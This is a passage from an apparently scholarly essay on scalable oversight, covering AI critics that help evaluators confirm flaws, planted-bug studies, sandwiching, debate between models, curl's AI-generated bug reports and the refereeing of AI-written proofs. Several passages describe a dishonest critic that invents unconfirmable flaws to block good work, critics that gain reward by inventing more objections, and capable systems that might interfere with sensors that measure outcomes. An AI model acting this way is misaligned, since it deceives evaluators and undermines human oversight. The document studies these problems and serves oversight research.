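| *Human-AI Complementarity* | Ratings from especially reliable human fact-checkers |
| Carro and colleagues | True and false statements that the researchers had prepared |
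| *EduPanel* | Errors that the researchers had planted |

In every row but one, a flaw counted only if somebody recognised it. A summary with a flaw that neither its author nor any evaluator could recognise would have passed as sound. The results therefore concern confirmable flaws and can't show how many others there were. The exception is the row that used automatic tests, which can fail a program even if nobody understands why. But anyone who can run the code can see a test fail, so most of the bugs these tests expose are confirmable too.

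Laypeople may be unable to confirm a flaw even after experts have confirmed it. Two of the experiments come close to testing this. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, laypeople faced errors that experts had identified, but nobody told them what the errors were. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, one debater argued for the right answer and an equally capable opponent argued against it, and 42% of the judges ended up wrong. Neither experiment shows how often laypeople would accept a correct expert objection if they heard it without an opposing argument.

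None of these experiments trained a policy on the evaluators' verdicts either. McAleese and colleagues write that the ideal test would compare policies trained with and without a critic's help, but that it was too expensive. They instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but acknowledged that critics might introduce consistent new biases into human judgements. The ceiling is another reason to doubt that assumption, because in the example of a thousand outputs the flawed share grew only in later rounds of training.

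## Why planted flaws cannot test the limit

To score a critique, an experimenter has to know what is wrong with the work. For a long program or a scientific argument, often nobody knows, so researchers plant errors themselves. This gives them a known answer to score against, but it also limits the kinds of error the experiment can contain.

### How contractors planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues call their procedure tampering. A contractor:

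1. edits code that ChatGPT wrote, so that it contains a subtle bug;
2. describes the bug in writing, as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code;
3. runs an existing AI critic on the altered code three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once; and
4. rates three AI critiques of the code alongside their own description.

The team didn't strictly enforce the third step, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler, and the researchers themselves found them harder to spot.

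McAleese and colleagues give four reasons for not simply using unaltered answers. Contractors' preferences between critiques depend partly on style. They may be unable to check obscure claims, and they may not notice an important problem that every critique leaves out. Many ordinary answers also contain no serious bug, so the critic learns little from critiquing them. When a bug is known, contractors can check whether a critique mentions it, and they agreed with each other more on that question than on any other. Critics trained without tampered code did much worse, even on natural bugs.

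These are good reasons to train a critic this way. But people can't confirm obscure claims, and tampering avoids this problem by leaving such cases out.

### What the planter already understands

The argument against using planted flaws to test the ceiling is short:

1. Whoever plants a flaw knows what they changed and why it is wrong.
2. They can explain this to a peer, meaning someone with similar knowledge, time and tools, who can then confirm the flaw.
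3. A sample of planted flaws therefore contains only flaws that the planter's peers can confirm.

Planted flaws can still be extremely hard to find. An example would be a false claim about the factors of RSA-2048, planted by the people who made the number.

The second step is only roughly true. Some planted flaws are harder to confirm than others, because the planter has seen the original code and a peer may not know the library it uses. But the planter understood every flaw they planted.

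In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 300 had confirmable flaws and 100 had only unconfirmable ones. Suppose a critic finds 90% of planted flaws and evaluators accept all of its correct objections to them. A developer who expects the same success on natural flaws would expect to catch 360 of the 400 flawed outputs, but would catch only 270, which is 90% of the 300 with confirmable flaws. The test would also have given 90% if all 400 had been confirmable, so this result is no evidence of whether there is a ceiling. A bad result would be more informative, because evaluators who reject correct objections to planted flaws will probably do no better with deeper flaws.

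The natural bugs that McAleese and colleagues used can't test the limit either, because reviewers had already caught every one of them. They were also, on average, less severe and easier to catch than the planted bugs.

Planted flaws can affect what a critic learns to mention. The critic trained on tampered code learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs.

Newer benchmarks have the same limitation. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tests AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten papers. Seven of the errors went undetected by every system, but the scoring relied on knowing what all 100 were. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) plants errors that range from subtle to blatant, which mainly varies how easy they are to notice. According to both papers, the planted errors may not resemble natural ones.

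### Letting a stronger model plant the flaws

McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs, which might make the bugs more like the models' own mistakes. A model with more knowledge than the evaluators could perhaps plant a flaw that they can't confirm, but someone has to establish that the flaw is real. If people do this by reading the model's explanation, they will keep only the flaws they can confirm. If they accept the model's claim without confirming it, they no longer have a known right answer.

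Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, built five collections of correct and flawed solutions, with expert notes on most of the errors. For one collection, GPT-4 put errors into worked solutions to problems in subjects such as mathematics and physics. The researchers reviewed each result by hand and kept 95 of the 187 problems. They dropped some because GPT-4 hadn't introduced a reasonable error, and others because the explanation had too little detail to verify.

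For another collection, GPT-4 put bugs into short competition programs, and automatic tests confirmed that each program then failed, so nobody had to understand a bug to know it was there. A stronger model could use the same method to plant flaws that are hard for people to confirm, as long as the evaluators can't run the tests. GPT-4's bugs were not that hard to confirm, since the programmers who set the human baseline told correct programs from flawed ones 98% of the time.

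### Making the evaluators weaker

Researchers can also choose evaluators who know less than the people who planted or identified the flaws. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed "sandwiching" a model between people who are worse at some task than the model and people who are better. The aim is to find a method that lets the weaker group match the stronger group's judgements. For example, people who can't program might supervise a coding model, using any help they can get from AI but none from programmers. Researchers use the experts' judgements only to measure success.

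This answers part of the argument. A surgeon can recognise flaws that a layperson can't confirm, so the experiment can include flaws above the layperson's ceiling and still have a known right answer.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version in which answer keys took the place of experts. People answered specialised exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to consult, with or without a chatbot:

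| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone (best result) | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Even with the chatbot, participants scored about 15 points below the experts on the exam questions. When the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 81% of those questions. Participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims because they couldn't check them. An experiment in which contractors review bugs planted by their peers would be much less likely to reveal this problem.

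The study also shows that the arrangement depends on particular conditions. Bowman and colleagues left out two of their ten participants, who scored 84% and 89% without help and so weren't weaker than the model. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which nobody could do while supervising a model on questions that are still open. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software by having non-experts specify a program and using expert supervision as the standard.

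What a test can show depends on how its evaluators are weaker. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Cotra's post suggests giving capable people too little time or withholding some of the facts. This is easy to arrange, but someone who runs out of time on a short story could have understood any passage in it. Time limits can imitate flaws that take too long to confirm, but not flaws that depend on an idea the evaluator lacks. Having laypeople judge specialist work comes closer to imitating flaws of the second kind.

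*FindTheFlaws* provides material for such experiments. For its science questions, experts, most with PhDs, revised wrong solutions to try to fool non-experts who could search the web. Each solution had to contain a clear first error that other experts would ideally agree on. The flaws are therefore hard for laypeople to find but easy for other experts to confirm, so they can't be used to test for a ceiling on experts.

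Recchia and colleagues filtered the rest of the collection in a similar way. They set aside 97 of 319 medical questions because neither of two clinicians had chosen the official answer, and it was unclear whether the clinicians or the answer key was wrong. In the arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, they excluded 890 of 4,843 sentences (18%) because only one reviewer had objected to them. These exclusions were sensible because a benchmark needs reliable answers. Many of the excluded cases may have reflected careless mistakes or matters of opinion, but they probably also included any flaws that experts struggle to confirm.

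Sandwiching can show whether a critic helps laypeople recognise what experts already know. Applying the result to experts who supervise a superhuman model requires assuming that the method still works when the model is better than they are. Cotra expects methods that work in several fields, and for people at several levels of skill, to keep working when models become slightly better than the best humans. That seems reasonable for a small step, but less so for a large one, because a critic's training data contains many explanations of surgery and none of an idea that no person has had. Failure in a sandwiching experiment is therefore stronger evidence than success, because a critic that can't explain a surgeon's objection to a layperson is unlikely to do better with a new idea.

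Experts who are better than the model are also becoming scarce. The newer version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model correctly identified the error in 80% of flawed medical answers, compared with 34% for a single clinician. A panel of clinicians might have done better. Cotra suggests giving experts and laypeople the same AI help and checking whether the two groups train similar models. But the models could be similar because the same AI misled both groups.

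### Waiting for the answer

A third approach is to study the model's natural errors. People judge an output with a critic's help, and a test, proof or experiment later settles whether the output was right. Nobody has to understand the flaw at the time, so the sample can include flaws that no person could have confirmed. Cotra's example is a model that predicts share prices. Researchers could train one version on the judgements of AI-assisted analysts and another on what prices did over the following year, then compare the two versions.

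McAleese and colleagues used automatic tests this way for their competition problems. The critics missed too many bugs for the results to show much about confirmation, but the researchers expect the approach to become more appealing as models improve.

Mathematics now looks especially promising. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how the company's model Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, largely without help. Researchers could ask people to judge a proof that an AI wrote in ordinary mathematical language, then have another AI translate it into a form that a computer can check. A computer-checked proof that one of the steps is false would show that the original proof was wrong, but a failed translation would not.

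Elsewhere, outcomes are harder to interpret. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 60% chance will see it fail to happen 40% of the time, so one bad outcome doesn't prove that the reasoning was flawed. A critic who correctly predicts that a drug will fail in a trial may have done so for the wrong reason. Some questions, including much of what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, may never be settled. Cotra also warns that highly capable systems could eventually interfere with the cameras and sensors that measure outcomes, and is therefore happier to use outcomes for checking oversight methods during research than to rely on them for training.

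### An experiment that could find a ceiling

The most informative experiment that seems feasible today would combine these designs, using mathematical proofs:

1. A strong model writes many proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Researchers collect 100 that contain a false step, as established by computer-checked proofs that the evaluators never see.
2. Mathematicians plant errors in 100 correct proofs, choosing errors that unaided reviewers miss about as often as the natural ones.
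3. Researchers tell a critic which step is false, and it writes the clearest objection it can without mentioning the computer's result. It also writes the most convincing objection it can to a correct step in each proof.
4. Students and specialists each see one objection to a proof and have either ten minutes or an hour to decide whether it is right. They give their opinion of the proof beforehand, since Recchia and colleagues point out that judges may already have a belief about the output.

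Telling the critic where the error is separates confirming a flaw from finding it. The false objections are there to catch evaluators who agree with everything. If $a_T$ is the share of true objections that evaluators accept and $a_F$ is the share of false ones, their score is

$$D = a_T - a_F$$

Someone who accepts every objection scores 0, and someone who always judges correctly scores 1.

If specialists scored 0.8 on planted errors but only 0.3 on natural ones, the gap would be evidence of a ceiling if it remained when they had an hour instead of ten minutes and when several different critics had tried to explain each error. The evidence would be stronger if the gap widened with proofs from more capable models. If specialists did about as well on natural errors as on planted ones, and kept doing so as the models improved, that would count against a ceiling in this field. Low scores on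 both would probably mean that the critics explain things badly or that the task is too hard.

If three specialists each spent an hour on every one of the 400 objections, they would need 1,200 hours in total. That is less than the roughly 1,700 hours of research by the 106 freelancers in the confirmation-bias experiment, though specialists cost more.

A follow-up could test what happens when a model optimises for the specialists' approval. Researchers would train a reward model on the specialists' verdicts and have it choose the best of 4, 16 or 64 new proofs. Specialists with a critic would review the chosen proofs, and a computer would check them afterwards. If there is a ceiling, specialists should reject fewer of the chosen proofs as the number of candidates grows, while the share of chosen proofs with false steps levels off or rises. If there is no ceiling, both should keep falling.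 This would take much less compute than training a new policy.

Proofs are unusually easy to critique because they consist of small, precise steps. If specialists can't confirm natural errors in proofs, they will probably also struggle with research that relies on looser arguments. Success with proofs would still leave open whether specialists can confirm errors in work that no computer can check.

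## Telling real flaws from invented ones

The proof experiment includes false objections because an objection can be convincing but false. Saunders and colleagues list as a limitation of their study that people may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good output from a good critique of a poor output. They avoided this problem by having writers record the flaws they had planted, but in ordinary use nobody has such a record.

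A fabricated flaw claim is a critique that alleges a nonexistent flaw, whether the critic is mistaken or dishonest. These claims can lead evaluators to reject sound work. They also give evaluators a reason to doubt true critiques, including critiques of flaws they can't confirm.

### How much an objection tells the evaluator

Suppose that 20% of a policy's outputs are flawed, and that a critic objects to 90% of the flawed outputs and 30% of the sound ones. To keep things simple, assume that every objection to a flawed output names its real flaw. For 1,000 outputs, the numbers are:

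| | Flawed outputs | Sound outputs | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The critic objects | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| The evaluator accepts 80% of real flaws and 5% of invented ones | 144 | 12 | 92% |
| The evaluator accepts half of both | 90 | 120 | 43% |

An objection from this critic raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to 43%. If the evaluator is good at telling real flaws from invented ones, their accepting the objection raises the chance to 92%. If the evaluator accepts both kinds at the same rate, the chance stays at 43%, however high or low that rate is. The evaluator's opinion then adds no information beyond the critic's track record.

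The same calculation is simpler with odds. With $a_T$ and $a_F$ again standing for the shares of true and false objections that the evaluator accepts, the odds that an output is flawed after an accepted objection are

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.9}{0.3} \times \frac{a_T}{a_F}$$

The first fraction describes the policy, the second the critic and the third the evaluator. With acceptance rates of 80% and 5%, the third fraction is 80/5 = 16, and the odds are 12 to 1. For flaws above the ceiling, the third fraction is close to 1.

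The first fraction also means that accepted objections become less reliable as the policy improves. If only 2% of outputs were flawed, the same critic and careful evaluator would reject about 14 flawed outputs and 15 sound ones per 1,000, so only about half of the accepted objections would be right.

### Catching more bugs by inventing more

Developers can make a critic raise more objections or fewer. McAleese and colleagues found in 2024 that a critique was more likely to catch a given bug if it made more claims, and that models which invented more bugs also caught more real ones. They compare this to the trade-off between precision, the share of a critic's objections that are right, and recall, the share of flaws it catches. The critic in the table has a precision of 43% and a recall of 90%.

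To balance thoroughness against invented problems, the researchers repeatedly forced the critic to quote part of the answer and comment on it, producing 28 candidate critiques of varying length. They scored each critique with a reward model and added a bonus for every quoted passage. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which covered more of the serious problems but also contained more petty or invented ones. Without this search, the trained critic was cautious and could be less thorough than ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs.

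Human reviewers invented far fewer problems than any of the models, and reviewers who filtered the critic's comments balanced thoroughness and accuracy better than the models did at any setting. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would train the best policy, and they describe the rate of invented and petty complaints as "still quite high". Those critics belonged to the GPT-4 family, so the rate is weak evidence about current models.

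How bold a critic should be depends on the evaluator. Suppose developers make the critic in the example bolder, so that it objects to 99% of flawed outputs and 60% of sound ones. The careful evaluator then catches 14 more flawed outputs but also wrongly rejects 12 more sound ones, and 87% of the objections they accept are still right. For an evaluator who can't tell real flaws from invented ones, that share falls from 43% to 29%. A bold critic is therefore most useful where flaws are easy to confirm and most harmful above the ceiling, where people can't confirm them.

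### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied how an evaluator's handling of objections affects its verdicts. The evaluator, or judge, was an AI model weaker than the one it was judging. A debate went like this:

1. The policy, which they call the proposer, answers a question.
2. A critic, which is a copy of the same model, reads the answer and decides whether to agree or disagree with it.
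3. The two present their arguments over two rounds.
4. The judge decides whether the answer is right.

The critic could agree with the policy's answer, and it was told that it would lose if it objected to an answer the judge found correct. Unlike some earlier debate experiments, this setup didn't require either side to defend a position it thought was wrong. The main comparison was consultancy, in which the policy defended its answer with no critic.

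The questions were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A program counted as right if it passed automatic tests, and a puzzle answer if it exactly matched a hidden grid. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

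Debate beat consultancy with three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference with the other two:

| Critic and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Critic's objections made to wrong answers | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Grids | 15.7 | 92% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Grids | 14.0 | 97% | 88% → 91% |
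| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 85% | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 | 83% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 67% → 53% |

The fourth column follows from the paper's counts of when critics agreed and disagreed. The last column covers only verdicts that turned out to be right.

Two conditions held for the three successful pairs and failed for the other two. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check instead of testimony to summarise. When the gpt-oss critic objected, it was right about as often as the larger Qwen critic, but it missed more than half of the wrong answers, and its judge did just as well without it. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. Five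 pairs is also a small sample, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

In the successful pairs, the share of all answers that judges wrongly approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges didn't wrongly reject more sound answers. A second policy that defended its own separate answer did not help the programming judges as much as the critic did, so the benefit didn't come simply from more text or computation. When the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement, without the later rebuttals, it reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94 to 99% of cases.

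The gain for the larger Qwen pair depended partly on the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt cut it to 7.3 points by improving the judge's performance without a critic. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal explain in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that the original prompt had urged the judge to be sceptical, which made it reject many more sound answers without catching many more wrong ones. Replacing the judge with a copy of the critic's model also cut the gain to 3.3 points under the original prompt. A critic therefore adds most when the judge is considerably weaker than the critic, as people would be when supervising a superhuman model.

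But the scores don't show that the judges could tell real objections from invented ones. In the three successful pairs, the judges' macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, and a judge that just copied the critic would have got the same score as the critic. Good screening should have made the judges more accurate than the critic. On the programming problems, the larger Qwen critic objected to sound answers in 3.5% of all cases, and its judge wrongly rejected sound answers in 3.4%. The judge may have caught some of the critic's false objections, but if so, it wrongly rejected almost as many other sound answers itself.

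### What invented objections look like

The transcripts include both good and bad checking. In one problem, a program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose branch sizes added up to a given total, or report that none existed. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the policy's program ruled out only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried three nodes with a total of 3, saw that the total could not be less than 5, and rejected the program.

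In another case, the gpt-oss critic correctly identified that a program failed when its input was zero. The flaw was easy to confirm, but the judge dismissed it by citing a special rule for zero that the program did not have, and approved the answer with 99% confidence.

Critics also invented flaws, though they more often approved wrong answers. They objected to correct answers in 0.8 to 1.7% of all cases on the grid puzzles and in 3.0 to 10.7% on the programming problems. One critic traced a correct program by hand but missed a step that lowered a counter at the end of each pass, so it concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the policy pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. On a grid puzzle, a critic worked out the right rule but misread a 6 in the policy's answer as a 7, and it repeated its claim even after the policy quoted the row again.

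Elasky and colleagues think invented objections were more common for code because it is easier to make them plausible there. A false rule for a grid puzzle has to fit several worked examples, but a false trace of a program can convince any reader who doesn't run the program. An AI model labelled the behaviour in the transcripts and no human checked its labels, but the rates of wrong objections come from the tests and hidden grids, not from those labels.

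The judges could also invent flaws themselves. In one debate, the policy and the critic both correctly said that a program was sound. The judge claimed that it would overwrite the wrong item in a list, although the line just above prevented this. Under the sceptical prompt, the judge had to work through an example independently and find an input that made the program fail before rejecting it. Elasky and colleagues suspect that these instructions encouraged it to invent a failure.

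An experiment that scores critics against a faulty answer key can reward invented objections and penalise true ones. In BigCodeBench, a widely used set of programming tasks, one task asks for a series of dates that includes both ends of a range. From 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test expected nine. A critic who said that a ten-day answer would fail the test was right, even though the answer did what the task asked. An AI review found ambiguities, faulty tests or other problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. Elasky and colleagues attribute the poor results of their earlier debates on these tasks to such problems.

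### Bug reports to the curl project

Maintainers of open-source software have had to judge many such claims. One example is curl, a widely used program and code library for transferring data over the internet. In 2019 the project began paying outsiders who reported genuine security vulnerabilities. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 of them, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer.

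By then, about 20% of the year's reports were what Stenberg calls AI slop, meaning worthless AI-generated text, and only about 5% had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities. Many of the others came from people who had misunderstood something or who may have hidden their use of AI. Three or four people from the seven-person security team looked at each report, and each spent half an hour to three hours on it. That comes to 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours for every genuine vulnerability. Most of the team worked on curl part time, and some might have had only three hours a week for it.

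People who sent false reports faced almost no penalty. HackerOne, the reporting platform, lowered their reputation when the team rejected a report, but they could open a new account. This resembles the critic's reward from earlier, $a - (1 - a)f$, with a penalty $f$ close to zero. The average payment was about $1,100, so even a report with a 1% chance of success was worth about $11 to someone who could produce it in minutes with a chatbot. Stenberg considered charging a fee that the project would refund for proper reports, but thought it would be hostile to newcomers. He also suspected that many senders believed they were helping, and a penalty does less to deter people who think they are right.

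The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". But the team couldn't ignore every report that came from an AI model, because by then Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

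Soon afterwards, the invented reports largely stopped. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop had not been a problem since March, although almost every report now involved AI. About 15 or 16% of reports described genuine vulnerabilities, roughly the same as before the flood of AI reports, and many more described ordinary bugs. Maintainers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. The end of payments can't explain a change across so many projects, so better AI models were probably a major cause.

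The reports were better, but the project was receiving about twice as many as in 2025, and by May Stenberg was spending almost every day checking them. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. They had a much better month, and no emergency arose, though Stenberg said afterwards that it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited.

In November 2026, an automated service from Anthropic sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with code for reproducing each problem. The maintainers' initial verdicts, as Stenberg reports them, were:

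| Verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| Genuine vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug, not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last claim had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 claims identified something that needed fixing. Most of the disagreement was about how much the problems mattered. Running the code can prove that a problem exists but not whether anyone will encounter it, and many of these problems involved strange combinations of settings that no real user was likely to try. The maintainers had also recently become stricter about what counted as a vulnerability.

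The same service had already led to a much more important report in September, when a researcher at Anthropic used it to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The report included everything needed to reproduce the flaw, and the curl team confirmed it within hours. If the team had rejected all such reports, it would have missed one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years.

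### Objections that nobody can settle

The curl maintainers could eventually settle most claims because they knew the code and could run it. An evaluator may be unable to settle an objection above the ceiling, however much effort they put in. In Leike's earlier example, a critic warns that a drug will damage the liver after twenty years. Another critic could say the same about a safe drug, and the evaluator would have the same trial data in both cases.

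A dishonest critic gains most by inventing flaws that the evaluator can't check, because the evaluator could catch and penalise other lies. Such a lie is no riskier than a true objection the evaluator can't check, and the critic doesn't have to find a real flaw first. If the evaluator believes it, the critic can block any output, including good work that would help people supervise the critic. A critic that is merely mistaken isn't trying to block good work, but the evaluator's verdicts can't correct it either. If they reward its mistake, the critic will keep making it, and the policy will learn to avoid something harmless.

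The earlier example of 1,000 outputs shows why no simple rule solves this. Suppose 50 of the 200 flawed outputs have only flaws that the evaluator cannot confirm, and the critic correctly objects to 45 of those 50. The critic also objects to 240 sound outputs, and the evaluator can disprove 180 of those objections. That leaves 105 objections that the evaluator can neither confirm nor disprove. Of these, 45 are true, which is 43% again.

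Accepting all 105 would remove 45 flawed outputs and 60 sound ones. Rejecting all 105 would keep the 60 sound outputs but let the 45 flawed ones through. Accepting a random half would remove about half of each. For a single batch, accepting all of them is worthwhile if letting a flawed output through does more than four-thirds as much harm as losing a sound one.

Training makes both rules worse. If the evaluator always accepts objections it can't confirm, the critic gets the same reward for inventing a flaw as for finding a real one. Only 50 outputs have real flaws that the evaluator can't confirm, but the critic can invent a flaw in any of the 800 sound ones. If it eventually raised an unconfirmable objection to all 850, only 6% of those objections would be true, no better than picking outputs from this group at random. The evaluator would then reject everything the policy produced.

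If the evaluator rejects every unconfirmed objection, the critic no longer gains by raising one, whether it is invented or true. All 50 flawed outputs then get through, so the rule that protects sound work from false objections also produces the ceiling.

Code that reproduces a problem helped the curl team because such code is much easier to write for a real bug than for an imaginary one. When people can't confirm a flaw, the evaluator has no usable evidence of this kind and can only go by how often the critic has been right about flaws that people could confirm or rule out.

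## The time, tools and expertise needed to confirm a flaw

The curl team might have needed days, not hours, to confirm September's serious vulnerability if the report had only described it. Confirmability therefore comes in grades, depending on what the evaluator needs:

| What the evaluator needs | Example of a flaw | Who settled it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A glance | A program has room for 22 items of a kind that comes in 23 | Anyone who sees both numbers | Seconds |
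| Minutes of work | A proof quotes a theorem that is not in the cited paper | Three mathematicians | Minutes |
| A tool | A function gives two different answers to the same question | The software's developers | About 90 minutes |
| A specialist | A proof ignores exceptions that a cited theorem allows | Three specialists | Two days at most |
| A team over months | Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has a gap | Several mathematicians | Two months |
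| Something nobody has yet | A drug damages the liver after twenty years | Nobody | Unknown |

The first two times are estimates, and the drug is Leike's hypothetical example. In the mathematical cases, the reviewers also had to find the flaw, so only confirming it would have taken less time.

### Flaws that a tool can settle

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of security flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. One was in NSS, a library that Firefox uses for encrypted connections. NSS reserved memory for 22 optional extensions to a connection, but there were 23, so it could write past the end of that memory. A reader can easily see the mistake once a critique gives both numbers.

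Most of the flaws on the dashboard are harder to see, so six outside security firms try to reproduce them. By 2 November 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. The confirmed flaws include some that others had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix. As at curl, people disagreed about how serious the flaws were. According to VulnCheck, a security company, Claude rated its findings as more severe than outside assessors did.

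More than 31,000 candidates had not been through this review, and Anthropic describes human checking as the slowest step in the process. Even flaws that are easy to confirm can go unchecked because there are too many of them.

A working demonstration is especially useful when a fault is spread across a program. One finding on the dashboard involves mistakes in two distant parts of the FreeBSD operating system, the terminal code and the memory-management code. They could let an ordinary user gain administrator rights. An evaluator would have to understand both parts to confirm this by reading the code. If they had a program that carries out the attack, they would only have to run it and check what rights it ends up with.

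The example with exact times comes from Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The security company was trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer when it found a bug in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean has a function that extracts a piece of a text. By its mathematical definition, the function correctly returns nothing when asked for a one-byte piece starting far beyond the end of the text, but the compiled version returned the whole text.

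Anyone can confirm this by running a test that compares the two results. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory-safety part of the bug about 90 minutes after the report, and the team adopted it about three hours after the report. Another developer fixed the remaining mismatch within five days.

### Flaws that need specialists

The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how 30 specialists met for two days in June 2026 to referee 39 AI-written solutions to ten problems. Two or three referees read each solution.

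Some of the errors needed little expertise to confirm. One solution relied on a theorem almost identical to the one it was supposed to prove, and cited a numbered proposition in an earlier paper as its source. Anyone who opened that paper could see that the proposition does not state this theorem.

Another solution, about a randomly changing system, cited a theorem as if it held for every starting state. The theorem holds only for almost every starting state, which allows exceptions as long as their total probability is zero. A layperson could look up the theorem and find the word "almost", but only a specialist would know that the argument fails if there are any exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error.

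They also noticed that AI solutions tended to work through routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". If this is typical, flaws are concentrated where they take the most work to confirm.

Even specialists can need months to find a flaw in a proof. Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and several mathematicians began checking it intensively. Two months later, as Anthropic recounts, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent another year trying to repair it, partly with Richard Taylor, and nearly gave up before he succeeded. The reviewers could confirm the gap long before anyone knew whether it could be repaired.

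An error that people overlook for years may still be easy to confirm. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood drew a map on which one of Kempe's recolouring steps gives two neighbours the same colour. Anyone could check this by colouring Heawood's map and following the step.

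A later case was much harder to settle. Around 1990, Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem about abstract structures that describe shapes. In 1998, Carlos Simpson published an argument that the theorem could not be true. Voevodsky explained in a 2014 essay that Simpson could not say where their proof went wrong, so it was unclear which side had made the mistake. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced themselves that it didn't apply. Simpson was right, but Voevodsky, one of the world's leading mathematicians, remained sure of the theorem for another fifteen years, until 2013.

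Developers can't give this much scrutiny to each of the thousands of verdicts used to train a model. The fifty-minute code reviews in the study by McAleese and colleagues were long enough for the first three grades. Most of the contractors couldn't confirm a flaw that requires a specialist, so such flaws were above their ceiling, along with flaws that nobody can confirm. They also rarely set aside work they couldn't judge. They could decline any task but declined only 4%, usually because the task was broken or not in English.

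### An AI critic and the referees disagree

AI evaluators can have similar trouble with specialist work. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that took part in the same round of First Proof. One copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticises it, and they repeat this for many rounds. When the critic accepts a proof, a fresh critic that hasn't seen the earlier drafts reviews it. The referees judged six of ProofCouncil's solutions correct up to minor revisions, more than for any other system.

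The fresh critic was useful on the tenth problem. The critic that had followed the drafts accepted them seven times, and the fresh one rejected them each time. The referees also found the final version incomplete.

On the eighth problem, the critic accepted a solution that the referees rejected. The problem was about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, such as the independence of vectors. A crucial step in the solution relied on a supposedly known fact and cited two works for it. One proves only a special case, and the other is irrelevant. The referees concluded that the claim was not in the literature.

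The referees could therefore confirm that the solution had a major gap. They thought the "fact" was probably true, but after a long time working on it they had only some ideas for a proof. A critic who said the solution hadn't proved the "fact" would have been right, but nobody at the meeting could have confirmed or refuted a claim that it was false. The referees also debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

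Schmitt and colleagues later gave GPT-5.5 Pro the solution to review in three stages:

1. With only the solution, the model partly identified the weak point but asked for minor revisions.
2. After seeing the human solution, it recognised that a substantial part was missing and asked for major revisions.
3. After seeing the referees' reports, it agreed with high confidence that the central claim was unproved and that the citations didn't support it.

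The model may have deferred to the referees at the last stage. The second stage is better evidence that it could recognise the flaw with more help, since the human solution doesn't comment on ProofCouncil's attempt. But nobody has such a solution when the problem is still open.
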